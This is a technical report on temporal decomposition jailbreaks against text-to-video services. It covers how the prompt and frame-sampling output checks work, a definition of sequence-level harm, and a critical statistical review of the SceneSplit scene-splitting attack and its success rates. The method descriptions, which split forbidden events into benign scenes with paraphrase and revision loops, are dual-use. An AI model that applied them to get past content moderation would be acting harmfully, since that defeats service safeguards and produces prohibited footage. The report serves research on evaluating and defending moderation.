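# Temporal decomposition attacks on text-to-video generators: prohibited content spread across frames, shots and scenes

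## How a text-to-video service makes and checks a clip

A text-to-video generator is a model that produces a short video from a written description, called a prompt. An image-to-video generator uses both a starting picture and a prompt. Google, ByteDance and other companies offer such models as online services. The user submits a request and gets back a clip, which in this report means the whole video returned for one request. The services forbid certain content. Google Cloud, for example, lists violence, hate, sexual material and dangerous content among the grounds for rejecting requests to its Veo generator. Temporal decomposition attacks are a way to get forbidden footage from such a service.

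### From noise to moving pictures

Most current generators are diffusion models. *Veo*, Google's technical report on its Veo 2 generator, describes diffusion as the de facto standard for modern image and video models. To train one, engineers mix random noise into real videos, at every strength from a slight grain to complete static, and have a neural network estimate the original from the noisy version. To make a new video, the network starts from static and removes some of the noise at each of many steps until a clean video remains. The network also receives an encoding of the prompt, which steers every step.

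Ho, Salimans and colleagues (2022), in *Video Diffusion Models*, carried this method over from still images. The noisy version at step $t$ is

$$\mathbf{z}_t = \alpha_t \mathbf{x} + \sigma_t \boldsymbol{\epsilon},$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the original, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is random noise, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of the mixture. From $\mathbf{z}_t$ and the text condition $\mathbf{c}$ the network computes an estimate of $\mathbf{x}$. In an image generator $\mathbf{x}$ is one picture. Ho and colleagues let it stand for a block of frames, typically 16, so that the whole block has one noisy version, one text condition and one estimate. All the frames emerge from the noise together, and the network never finishes the first before starting on the second.

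The frames influence one another through attention, an operation in which a network computes its result for one position using information from other positions, weighted by relevance. Ho and colleagues used spatial attention inside each frame and added temporal attention, which links the same spot across all the frames of the block. *PhaseBreak* (2026), a paper on protecting photographs against unwanted animation, describes a similar arrangement in image-to-video generators, with a square table of weights covering every pair of frames. If a blue vase begins to take shape on the left of frame 5, that information reaches the same spot in frames 4 and 6, and in frame 16 as well. Ho and colleagues also gave the network the relative positions of the frames, so that it could tell earlier frames from later ones.

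According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, frames become independent images without temporal attention. Ho and colleagues used this to train one model on both photographs and videos. Designs have changed since 2022, and *Understanding Attention Mechanism in Video Diffusion Models* (2025) reports no consensus on the best way to combine spatial and temporal attention, but attention between frames is still a standard way to keep a video consistent.

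Ho and colleagues also tried to make videos longer than one block by generating a second block while feeding the finished first block into the model alongside it. The new frames looked good on their own but often did not fit the frames before them, because the updates to the new frames lacked a mathematical term that tied them to the finished ones. When the researchers added a correction based on how well the model could reconstruct the first block, the two blocks fitted together much better. Within a single block, the frames are connected because the model removes noise from all of them together.

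Current systems apply the same principle on a larger scale. Veo 2 compresses the video into a numerical representation that covers both picture and time, then removes the noise there. *Between Safe Boundaries* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes modern text-to-video generators in general as removing noise from one compressed video under one shared condition. A phrase about the end of a clip can therefore affect the frames at its start.

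A prompt also leaves most of the video unspecified. A twenty-word prompt about a vase on a table leaves out the colour of the wall, the direction of the light or what happens between two moments that the user mentions, so the generator has to supply these details. Google's Veo report describes the task as depicting what the user asked for "while filling in all of the underspecified aspects of the scene".

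### Shots and scenes

A shot is a stretch of video without a cut. For these attacks, a scene is one step of the story a prompt describes, and it may or may not become a separate shot. For example, a prompt in which a woman carries a vase into a kitchen and then fills it with flowers has two scenes. The generator may show both in one shot, or cut from the doorway to the flowers.

Clips are now long enough to hold several shots and scenes. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Two Frames Matter*, tested five-second clips. ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) gives a range of 4 to 15 seconds for the company's newer generator. In November 2026, the Chinese laboratory Sand.ai released a model that produces up to 30 seconds of video in one pass, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound*. At the model's 25 frames a second, that is 750 frames.

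*PersonaShot* (2026), a benchmark for videos with several shots, sorts generators by how much of the structure the user has to write. Some take a separate prompt for each shot, some take an overall description plus a caption for each shot, and others need only a sentence or a theme and generate the storyboard automatically. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 follows a written storyboard but can also plan the order of shots without one.

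According to Google's developer guide, *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, the model produces a few different shots by default, and a user who wants one unbroken take has to ask for it. The prompt can assign events to times. For example, a person might walk for the first three seconds, stop and turn during the next three, then run. A user can also supply the first and last images and have the model generate the video between them. Filmmakers and advertisers want these features for ordinary work, so a prompt in several steps is not a sign of bad intent.

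### The checks before and after the generator

Chen and colleagues describe a text-to-video service as a three-part pipeline. A prompt check first screens the user's request. If the request passes, the generator produces a clip. An output check then examines the clip, and the user receives it only if it passes too.

Not every system has all three parts. Chen and colleagues list both checks for the commercial services Pixverse and Seedance, only an output check for Hailuo and Kling, and neither for the openly available models Wan, CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, which anyone with suitable hardware can run. The entries for commercial services are less certain because outsiders cannot observe any vendor's deployed system, as Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*. They built their own version of such a system from publicly documented safety tools instead.

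The simplest prompt check is a word list. In the version that Cao and colleagues use, the service refuses any prompt that contains a listed word or phrase. A text classifier, a model that sorts prompts into acceptable and unacceptable, is more flexible. It works on either the words themselves or an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. A service can also give the prompt to a language model that has the content rules and reasons about whether the prompt breaks them. OpenAI does this in its image service ChatGPT Images 2.5, where a safety model trained to reason about the intent of prompts checks the input text and pictures, then the generated picture.

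Output checks often come from image moderation as well. In a common design, which both Peng and colleagues and Cao and colleagues describe, the service samples frames from the clip and uses an image classifier to score each one for harmfulness. Cao and colleagues sample 8 frames out of 97. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, the service withholds the entire clip. A stricter threshold blocks more harmful videos but also more harmless ones. Cao and colleagues set theirs so that the check wrongly blocks a fixed share of harmless clips.

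Real services can go further than this. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes classifiers that work on prompts, video frames, written scene descriptions and transcripts of the sound. It also describes a "reasoning monitor", a model trained to apply OpenAI's content policies to the finished output. To test the system, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from people who were trying to break the rules, ran them through a version of the generator without the usual restraints, and measured how much of the unsafe material the checks stopped. For violence and gore, the checks stopped 95.10% of the unsafe material and let through 97.00% of the harmless material. For self-harm, the figures were 99.70% and 94.60%. OpenAI reports these results by topic and gives no separate figure for content that becomes apparent only over several frames. The Sora product has been unavailable since 26 April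 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

Users learn little about these checks. On Google Cloud, a prompt that triggers a filter returns an error message, sometimes with a numerical code for the category. If the output check blocks a video, the user may simply receive fewer videos than requested.

### A service that forbids breaking a vase

A hypothetical service has one rule: no clip may show a vase being broken. A user openly asks for such a clip with a prompt about a man who knocks a vase off a table so that it shatters on the floor.

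A word list blocks this request if "shatters" is on the list. If it isn't, a text classifier can still recognise the description because it resembles other descriptions of breakage. A language model given the rule can recognise it even more easily, since the prompt names the object and what happens to it.

If the service has no prompt check, or the check wrongly passes the prompt, the generator produces a clip in which the vase stands on the table, tips, falls and bursts on the floor, where the pieces lie until the end. If the output check takes 8 frames at even intervals from a clip of 97, it examines about one frame in twelve, and several of those will probably come from after the impact. If even one frame showing the broken vase scores above the threshold, the service withholds the whole clip. A monitor that assesses the output against the written rule would also reject it.

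The user may then try a jailbreak, a request built to get past a system's safety measures and still obtain the forbidden result. A prompt for an intact vase on a sunny windowsill passes every check but isn't a jailbreak, because it doesn't get the user the forbidden result.

Researchers who study jailbreaks of commercial services usually assume black-box access. Like an ordinary customer, the attacker can send prompts and see the resulting clip or refusal, but cannot see or change the generator's internal parameters or the filters. Peng and colleagues also limit the number of videos the attacker can generate, because each one takes considerable computing power and services often charge for it.

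The usual measure of a jailbreak method is its attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which the service returns a video that a judge calls harmful. If researchers try 100 forbidden requests, receive 60 videos and the judge finds 45 of them harmful, the rate is 45%, because refusals and harmless videos both count as failures. The judge may be a person or another model, and the rate depends on how the judge examines the video.

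A temporal decomposition attack splits a forbidden event over time so that each piece of the request looks harmless when checked alone. The footage shows that event when the pieces are played in order.

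## What it means for a sequence to be harmful when its parts are not

A hypothetical video service forbids clips of vases breaking. A clip might show a crack spreading down the side of a vase until the two halves begin to lean apart. Any single frame could be a museum catalogue photograph of a cracked vase, but played in order, the frames show a vase breaking. Such a clip has sequence-level harm, which means that its prohibited meaning comes from the order or connection of the frames and is not present in any single frame.

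The idea goes back to Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), whose *T2VSafetyBench* is a set of test prompts for measuring how often video generators produce unsafe content. They used "temporal risk" to describe cases where individual frames may appear harmless but the whole sequence conveys something inappropriate. Of the other researchers who took up the idea, some mean that the frames are harmless and others mean that the sentences in the prompt are, and a clip can meet either condition without meeting the other.

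### Four questions about one request

A service can check each piece of text, the whole prompt, each frame and the whole clip. In the table below, a word list containing "shatters" is used to check each sentence, and a language model given the no-breaking rule checks the whole prompt. An image classifier checks each frame, flagging loose pieces of pottery but passing cracked vases, and a person watches the whole clip. The generator makes every clip, even if a text check flags the prompt, so that all four results can be compared.

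| Request and resulting clip | Each piece of text | Whole prompt | Each frame | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher writes "the vase shatters" on a blackboard; the clip shows a grammar lesson | Flagged | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A cat walks along a shelf towards a vase; the generator adds a fall and a floor covered in pieces | Passes | Passes | Flagged | Flagged |
| A vase stands at a table's edge, a cat jumps up, a woman fetches a broom; in the clip the vase never falls | Passes | Flagged | Passes | Passes |
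| A restorer glues a vase together, starting from loose pieces | Passes | Passes | Flagged | Passes |
| A vase is whole, then has a thin crack, then a crack from rim to foot; the clip shows the crack growing | Passes | Flagged | Passes | Flagged |

Only the growing crack is sequence-level harm. The definition concerns the footage, so whether the prompt passes is irrelevant. With the cat on the shelf, the damage comes from infilling, where the model fills in events that the prompt does not describe, but the pieces are visible in a single frame. The prompt with the broom implies an accident that the clip doesn't contain. If a prompt check lets it through, the outcome is "passed but safe", meaning the request succeeds and the video is harmless.

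Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TrajShield*, a paper on a defence that rewrites risky prompts, run some of these cases together. They define "temporally emergent risk" as a harmless-looking prompt that the generator develops into unsafe content. Their example is a heated argument between two men in a car park, which may turn into physical contact as the video goes on. This is the cat on the shelf again. The prompt passes, the later frames do not, and an output check could catch them, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. In simplified notation, their formula for the risk of a clip $V$ is

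$$R(V) = \max_{a \le b} S(a, b),$$

where $S(a, b)$ is 1 if the stretch of video from frame $a$ to frame $b$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Since $a$ may equal $b$, a stretch can be one frame long. A clip with a plainly visible punch can therefore get the same value as a clip in which every frame passes. Elsewhere in the paper they use a narrower notion, "transition risk", for a change that escalates towards harm even if neither the state before it nor the state after it is unsafe. The growing crack fits that description much better.

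For models that take an image and text together, *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses $S_tS_i \to U$ for safe text and a safe image that jointly lead to an unsafe result, and $S_tU_i \to U$ for safe text with an unsafe image. An image check can help if the image is unsafe, but not if both parts are safe.

### Harmless according to whom

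Every verdict in the table depends on a particular checker. If the image classifier flagged cracks as well as loose pieces, the last row would no longer be a case of sequence-level harm, even though the clip would be the same. The claim that every frame is harmless is therefore incomplete without a description of who or what examined the frames and by which rule.

In Cao and colleagues' strictest category, a clip is harmful as a whole, but all 97 of its frames pass the image classifier Q16 at a fixed threshold. They point out that the category depends on Q16, not on human opinions of the frames. The threshold is also uncertain. They set it using 30 harmless clips, and resampling those clips gave values from 0.28 to 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1.

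Other checkers did not fully agree with Q16. Cao and colleagues showed the 29 saved clips in the strict category, one frame at a time, to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that interprets pictures and text, and it flagged 24.1% of the clips. By a human standard, the frames were harmless. People who saw a single frame from such a clip rated it as worth blocking 5.4% of the time, against 4.6% for frames from harmless videos, a difference small enough to be chance.

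A claim that a whole sequence is harmful should also say who judged it. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies sets of images that are harmless individually but harmful in combination. It counts an image as safe if it complies with community safety guidelines when viewed independently. To label the sets, the researchers asked three leading models and accepted a verdict only if all three agreed. The models disagreed so often that the researchers brought in four human annotators, two for each set. In a later test on 287 harmful and 287 harmless sets, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 75.61% of the harmful sets and 93.73% of the harmless ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 94.08% and 67.25%. A team using Claude Opus 4.6 as its judge would therefore report more sequence-level harm than one using GPT-5.4, and some of the extra cases would be false alarms.

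### The definition and three tests

With the checkers named, the definition can be exact. For a clip $V$ with frames $f_1, \dots, f_T$, let $s(f_t)$ be the frame checker's harm score for one frame and $h(V)$ the score that a whole-clip judge gives after assessing the frames together and in order. In the notation of Cao and colleagues, slightly shortened, the clip must satisfy

$$\max_{1 \le t \le T} s(f_t) \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad h(V) > \theta,$$

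where $\tau$ and $\theta$ are the two thresholds. Even the most suspicious frame passes, yet the clip does not.

The two conditions are not quite enough. A clip could satisfy both only because a poor frame checker overlooked an obviously shattered vase in frame 40. Three tests help to find where the prohibited meaning lies.

- **Single frame:** show each frame alone. If the forbidden content is visible in any of them, the harm is not sequence-level.
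- **Shuffle:** show all the frames in random order. If the harm disappears, it depended on the order.
- **Removal:** take out one frame. If the harm disappears, that frame was indispensable, either because it showed the forbidden content or because it linked the others.

*Only Time Can Tell* (Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues, 2019) explains why showing viewers a single frame of a video is different from showing them all its frames shuffled. A single frame removes most of the pictures as well as the order of events, so a viewer who fails to recognise an action may have needed a better picture. Shuffling removes only the order, but viewers connect neighbouring frames and see movement that never happened. To avoid this, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues showed successive frames alternately on the left and right halves of the screen, which turned the video into something like a slide show.

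They used this method to find human actions that people can recognise only when the frames are in order, and selected 50 of the 574 types of action in two video collections. Some looked much like a related action once the frames were shuffled, as with sneezing and yawning. Others were pairs that people tended to confuse, such as opening and closing. For most of the 574, shuffling impaired recognition much less. If forbidden events resemble ordinary actions in this respect, probably only a minority of the harmful content that generators can produce depends strictly on order.

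Cao and colleagues in effect ran the single-frame and shuffle tests on 61 clips that a model had judged harmful although their sampled frames passed, with 64 harmless clips for comparison. They divided 110 people into five groups, each of which saw the clips in only one form. People who watched the unaltered videos wanted to block the harmful clips 70.6% of the time, compared with 59.8% for those who saw eight still frames in order. The rate fell to 16.0% for shuffled videos, 12.9% for reversed videos and 9.8% for a single frame. For the harmless clips, it was about 5% in every form.

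The still frames worked almost as well as the video, so smooth motion can't be essential. Reversing the video kept the motion smooth but removed most of the effect, so order is the likely explanation. However, the participants' question used the same description of the harm as the model's instructions, which for most of these clips was an unsafe action or theme "that emerges only from the SEQUENCE of frames". Someone looking at a single frame can hardly answer yes to that, so the wording may have exaggerated the contrast between single frames and sequences.

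Cao and colleagues' judge model was much less sensitive to order than their human participants. It still classified 54% of the shuffled clips as harmful, while a majority of participants did so for only 11%. A shuffle test that uses a model as the viewer can therefore understate how much order matters.

### A theft, a flash of violence and an insult

*TempQ-Jail* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates sequence-level harm with a pickpocket. A person approaches a pedestrian, reaches out to touch the pedestrian's clothing, and walks away. Each step alone may not show a crime, but in that order they can amount to a theft.

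Whether the pickpocket example passes the single-frame test depends on how the generator shows the touch. A hand on a coat could belong to a friend or a tailor, but a hand drawing a wallet out of a pocket is visible theft, and an image classifier could in principle flag that frame. If the wallet is never shown, shuffling the frames would probably weaken the impression of theft, though a viewer might still work out the story. Removing one frame would change nothing because its neighbours are almost identical, so the removal test has to take out a whole step. Without the touch, the clip shows only two people crossing paths. The example therefore meets the definition as long as the theft stays out of sight, but then some judges who see the whole clip may not recognise a theft either.

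A calm clip with a single violent frame differs because that frame is harmful on its own. It stays violent if the frames are shuffled, and removing it leaves a harmless video. This is brief visible harm, meaning prohibited content that can be seen in single frames, but only in a few of them. In the vase example, it would be one frame of loose pieces in the middle of a sunny windowsill scene.

Output checks can miss both kinds of harm, but the remedies differ. If the service samples only a few frames, it can skip the one that shows brief visible harm. Checking every frame solves that, provided the classifier recognises the content, and the service could then cut or blur the frame. The same classifier would still miss the growing crack, because each frame passes on its own, so that clip needs a check that assesses the frames together.

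The single-frame ratings in the study by Cao and colleagues fit this division. Some of their clips had passed only because the output check did not sample a frame that Q16 would have flagged. People wanted to block single frames from those clips 13.7% of the time, clearly more than the 4.6% for frames from harmless videos. The rate for frames from the strict clips was 5.4%, hardly different from the rate for harmless ones.

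Fang and colleagues also treat brief danger separately, but for another purpose. Under their stricter measure, an attack succeeds only if the request passes the prompt check, the video shows dangerous content, the content matches the original intent, and the danger persists over time. A clip with one violent frame would fail the last condition, even though a viewer might find it upsetting. Persistence also doesn't show that the harm depends on the sequence, since a vase lying in pieces for the whole clip is visible in every frame.

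Suppose a clip shows a respectful photograph of people from some ethnic group and then a photograph of vermin. Each picture is acceptable alone, but together they insult the group. The clip meets the wider definition because the insult comes from the connection between the pictures. It might not meet the stricter definition of Cao and colleagues, who call harm order-dependent if rearranging the frames changes the judge's score, because swapping the two pictures changes very little.

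Order matters little here, and the harm does not require a video. Of the 1,434 harmful picture sets that Lv and colleagues collected, 270 concern hate and extremism. Showing a checker all the pictures at once isn't enough, because it also has to work out how they relate to each other. When the researchers merged each set into one composite image, OpenAI's moderation service caught only 16.38% of the harmful sets. GPT-5.4 caught 58.54% of the composites, compared with 75.61% when it received the pictures separately.

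Rapid flashing can injure a viewer even when each frame is harmless, but it is not sequence-level harm in the sense used here because the flashing has no prohibited meaning. A fast alternation of white and black frames, for example, can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. A check could detect it by measuring changes in brightness, without interpreting the pictures. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for video models, also treats the two separately, with one category for content that becomes harmful only in sequence and another for physical harm, which includes rapid flashing.

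### The categories of T2VSafetyBench

The first version of Miao and colleagues' benchmark had a single category for temporal risk, with three types. In the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference, these types are three of the 14 categories: sequential action, dynamic variation and coherent context. All three share the criterion that "the entire sequence presents NSFW content through continuity between frames" (NSFW means "not safe for work").

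**Sequential action** covers actions whose individual frames are benign but whose continuous sequence is harmful. This is almost identical to the definition, and the pickpocket without the visible wallet belongs here. Prompts from this category do not always produce such clips. Cao and colleagues submitted 52 of them unchanged to LTX-Video, an openly available generator, and made four clips from each. For 25.0% of the prompts, at least one clip was judged harmful as a whole while all its frames passed Q16.

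**Dynamic variation** covers unsafe content that appears as one thing turns into another, and it meets the definition only in some cases. In one example from Miao and colleagues, a man eating a burger turns into a pig. Both are harmless, so any insult lies in the change. In another, a benevolent god becomes a demon. They present a clip of this as harmless frame by frame, but when they gave the same prompt to four generators, they blurred the pictures from two of them for publication. Those two clips largely skipped the god and showed something of the demon, which was evidently disturbing enough without any transformation.

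*The Price of Consistency* (2026) adapts the benchmark to image-to-video generators and tightens the wording to require innocuous frames in all three categories. But it still describes dynamic variation as the transformation of a benign target into "an unsafe object". If the object is unsafe to look at, the frames that show it are not innocuous. The two requirements are consistent only if "unsafe" refers to what the object means after the change.

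**Coherent context** covers unsafe content that emerges when the viewer links elements over time. In an example from Miao and colleagues, a billboard shows the first half of an obscenity and then the second. This passes all three tests: each half is meaningless alone, the reverse order spells nothing, and the word disappears if either half is missing. Their other example, "harmful subtitles", is less clear, because an output check that can read text can find a subtitle containing a complete slur from a single frame.

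Judges also agree least on this category. Miao and colleagues gave GPT-4o the prompt and one frame per second of each clip, then compared its ratings with those of human viewers. The correlation was 0.752 for sequential action, 0.702 for dynamic variation and 0.627 for coherent context, the lowest of all 14 categories. GPT-4o rated 43.1% of the coherent-context videos from the generator Pika unsafe, while people rated only 18.1% unsafe. Miao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o has a limited ability to interpret such links. The prompt may also have influenced its ratings, despite an instruction to judge the frames alone, because a written description can supply a connection that the pictures lack.

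Cao and colleagues tried 71 coherent-context prompts unchanged, again generating four clips from each, and no clip was both rated harmful by the judge and accepted by the output check. The billboard example shows that sequence-level harm of this kind is possible, but the generator they used rarely produced it.

### Dividing a picture and dividing time

People who attack image generators also break forbidden content into harmless-looking parts. Fang and colleagues describe a method called DACA that separates an event into objects, actions, surroundings and relationships, then recombines them in less direct language. For a still picture of a broken vase, the parts might be curved pieces of blue china, a wet floor and scattered flowers.

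The generator draws all of these in the same picture, so they are separate only in the text. The finished image shows a broken vase, and the output check examines the same image the user will receive. In a video, the parts can also stay separate in the footage. The whole vase is in one frame, the thin crack in another and the parted halves in a third, so a check that examines frames one by one never examines the whole event.

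A temporal decomposition attack divides a request over time, but the generator may not produce footage in which the harm is divided the same way. Given the steps of the growing crack, it might finish with the vase in pieces on the floor, which is visible harm, or leave the crack unchanged, which is no harm. Only the resulting clip can show whether the attack produced sequence-level harm.

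## Splitting one event into several scenes

SceneSplit is a jailbreak method that turns a forbidden request into a short list of numbered scenes. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy*, describe it as splitting a harmful story into scenes that are each harmless alone. The user sends the whole list as one prompt and receives one clip, so the prompt check and the generator both get all the scenes at once.

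In this method, a language model splits the event into steps and describes each step in milder words. If an attempt fails, software revises the prompt based on the result and tries again. It can also draw on what worked for similar requests.

Lee and colleagues explain the method in terms of the "generative output space", all the videos a generator might produce from a given prompt. A single scene permits many different videos, most of them safe, but several scenes together permit far fewer, and Lee and colleagues say those are likely to contain the forbidden event.

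### The argument applied to a vase

The earlier prompt with the vase at the table's edge, the cat and the broom has three scenes and doesn't mention a fall. In this illustration, 1,000 different videos would fit the first scene, and the vase breaks in 20 of them. These numbers and the ones below are invented.

| Scenes in the prompt | Videos that fit | Videos in which the vase breaks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
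| Vase at the edge | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Vase at the edge, cat jumps up | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Vase at the edge, cat jumps up, woman fetches a broom | 10 | 8 | 80% |

Each added scene rules out most of the remaining videos, and it rules out a larger share of those in which the vase survives, because people seldom fetch a broom when nothing has broken. The comparison is reasonable because a generator has learned from real footage which events tend to go together, although it doesn't pick from a pool of finished videos.

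Fewer possible videos do not have to mean more harmful ones. Suppose the woman waters a plant instead of fetching a broom, and that this happens in one video out of ten whether or not the vase breaks. The 50 videos shrink to 5, and the vase breaks in 1 of them, which is still 20%. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ stand for videos that fit the first and second scenes, and $F$ for videos that show the forbidden event, then

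$$P(F \mid A_1, A_2) = P(F \mid A_1) \times \frac{P(A_2 \mid F, A_1)}{P(A_2 \mid A_1)}.$$

The fraction exceeds 1 only if the second scene is more common in videos with the forbidden event than in all videos that fit the first scene. The broom meets this condition, but the watering can doesn't. Lee and colleagues therefore need separate evidence that extra scenes make the videos more alike and that those scenes make the videos more harmful.

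### A test with five prompts

Lee and colleagues tested both claims on five SceneSplit prompts, each with three scenes. For each prompt, they tried every scene alone, every pair, and all three together, and generated three videos per combination. This gave 15 videos for each combination across the five prompts, and 105 in all.

To measure how much the videos varied, they had a model write a caption for each one and turned the captions into embeddings. The divergence of a set of three videos is

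$$D = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\left(s_{12} + s_{13} + s_{23}\right),$$

where $s_{12}$ is the cosine similarity between the captions of videos 1 and 2, and so on. Three identical captions would give 0. The researchers also counted the unsafe videos in each set and averaged both measures over the five prompts.

| Scenes in the prompt | Caption divergence | Unsafe videos out of 3, on average | Unsafe videos out of 15 |
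|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.219 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 only | 0.242 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 only | 0.220 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.151 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.177 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.194 | 1.0 | 5 |
| All three | 0.081 | 2.2 | 11 |

As the argument predicts, divergence falls and the number of unsafe videos rises with each added scene, regardless of which scenes are combined.

But the test is very small. Even 11 successes in 15 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 92%, and these trials were not independent, because each prompt supplied three videos. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, warns that related items can make a result look far more precise than it is. In the extreme case, where a prompt gives either three unsafe videos or none, the study has only five independent observations.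 Even if the full sequence had beaten a single scene for all five prompts, chance alone would make all five results agree, in one direction or the other, one time in 16. The standard formulas for error bars don't help with so few cases, because they usually make the uncertainty look dramatically smaller than it is, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*.

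Lee and colleagues also give no rule for choosing the five prompts. If they took prompts that had already succeeded as complete sequences, the comparison favored those sequences over their parts.

The fall in divergence is the less surprising half of the result. Image generators show something similar with long prompts that have nothing to do with harm. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, took long, detailed prompts, made six images from each, and compared them with images made from only the first sentence or the first three. With every generator they tested, the longer the prompt, the more alike the images were. Even hairstyles and backgrounds that the prompt left open became more uniform. Ruan and colleagues express the expected effect as

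$$H(X \mid c_l) \le H(X \mid c_s),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, $X$ is the generated image, and $c_l$ and $c_s$ are the long and short prompts. Strictly, extra information lowers entropy on average and not in every single case, but their measurements agree with the inequality.

Three scenes about a picnic would therefore probably make the videos more alike too. The captions may exaggerate the effect, since captions that list the same three scenes resemble each other whatever else happens in the videos. The count of unsafe videos is better evidence for the argument, because a prompt's length alone gives no reason to expect more harm. The test makes the argument plausible for these five prompts, but it doesn't show how often the argument holds. It also doesn't show whether the division into scenes matters more than the added detail, because Lee and colleagues did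 not include an undivided prompt of the same length and with the same details.

### Results with up to 15 attempts

In the much larger main experiment, Lee and colleagues tested SceneSplit against five commercial services with 220 prompts from Miao and colleagues' benchmark, 20 from each of 11 categories, and allowed up to 15 attempts per prompt. GPT-4o scored the videos, though its reliability as a judge is a separate question.

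The baselines were the original prompts and RPG-RT, an attack developed for image generators. RPG-RT was allowed up to 15 modifications per prompt.

| Service | Original prompts | RPG-RT | SceneSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luma Ray2 | 39.5% | 52.3% | 77.2% |
| Hailuo | 40.9% | 55.9% | 84.1% |
| Veo 2 | 33.1% | 61.8% | 78.2% |
| Kling 1.0 | 37.2% | 57.7% | 78.6% |
| Sora 2 | 30.5% | 34.1% | 68.6% |

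The rates for Luma Ray2, Veo 2 and Kling 1.0 are too close to rank, because with 220 prompts each has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way. The attack succeeded clearly less often on Sora 2 than on Hailuo, but it still worked for more than two thirds of the forbidden requests on Sora 2.

RPG-RT is the more suitable comparison because it was allowed as many attempts as SceneSplit. The researchers adapted it only to Veo 2, which put it at some disadvantage on the other services, but SceneSplit also beat it on Veo 2, by 16 points.

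The original prompts are a poor comparison for the full method. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such comparisons to setting two-year survival under one medical treatment against three-year survival under another. If a prompt has a probability $p$ of succeeding once, the probability of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts is

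$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

A prompt that works one time in ten has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, even without rewriting. Chouldechova and colleagues showed this effect with the chatbot Llama 2. They asked it each of 160 unaltered questions 50 times, with a setting that made the answers more random, and got a success rate of 83%. Other researchers had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, though with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who counts the best of many attempts also repeat the unaltered prompt as many times.

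Lee and colleagues did not do this, but they ran a related test on Veo 2. When each request got five attempts, each with a newly divided prompt, 46.4% succeeded. When the software instead revised the prompt after each failure, 60.9% did. The difference is well beyond sampling error, so revising the prompt worked better than dividing it afresh each time. Part of any such gain may still come from luck, as Cao and colleagues point out about searches that choose and score the same videos.

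The average also hides large differences between kinds of content. SceneSplit succeeded on 90% to 100% of the violence prompts on every service, but its success rate for pornography ranged from 10% on Sora 2 to 60% on Hailuo. These figures are rough because each is based on 20 prompts. For violence on Hailuo and Kling, where all 20 prompts succeeded, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, but an exact calculation allows for a true rate as low as 83%. The 10% for pornography on Sora 2 represents 2 successes, which allows for a true rate anywhere from 1% to 32%.

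Only two of the 11 categories, sequential action and dynamic variation, concern harm that develops over time. SceneSplit's success rate in these was 80% to 95%, but the original prompts already had a rate of 40% to 65%. The other categories include gore and pornography, which an image classifier can in principle find in a single frame. Lee and colleagues did not check whether each frame of their successful videos was harmless on its own. Their success rate measures how often a divided request led to a harmful clip, and many of those clips may have contained plainly visible harm.

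### The effect of splitting in one attempt

Lee and colleagues also tested division and paraphrase without any revision to find out what each contributes. They tried each of the 220 requests once in its original form, once with division alone, once with paraphrase alone, and once with both. Their illustration of division alone shows a prompt cut into numbered scenes with its wording nearly unchanged.

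The sampling error of these rates follows from a formula that Miller gives for results that are either success or failure:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For the original prompts on Veo 2, $p$ is 0.331 and $n$ is 220, so the standard error is 3.2 points. The standard error of the difference between two rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is between 4.4 and 4.7 points here. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a difference has to be at least about 9 points for the range to exclude zero.

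| Service | Form of the prompt | Success rate | Difference from original, in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2 | Original | 33.1% | | |
| Veo 2 | Division alone | 37.7% | +4.5 | −4.4 to +13.5 |
| Veo 2 | Paraphrase alone | 30.0% | −3.2 | −11.9 to +5.5 |
| Veo 2 | Both | 42.7% | +9.5 | +0.5 to +18.6 |
| Hailuo | Original | 40.9% | | |
| Hailuo | Division alone | 53.6% | +12.7 | +3.5 to +22.0 |
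| Hailuo | Paraphrase alone | 42.7% | +1.8 | −7.4 to +11.0 |
| Hailuo | Both | 56.4% | +15.5 | +6.2 to +24.7 |

Dividing the event into scenes clearly raised the success rate on Hailuo, with or without paraphrase. On Veo 2, division alone may have had no effect, and the result for division with paraphrase was barely statistically significant, which is weak evidence given that the table contains six comparisons.

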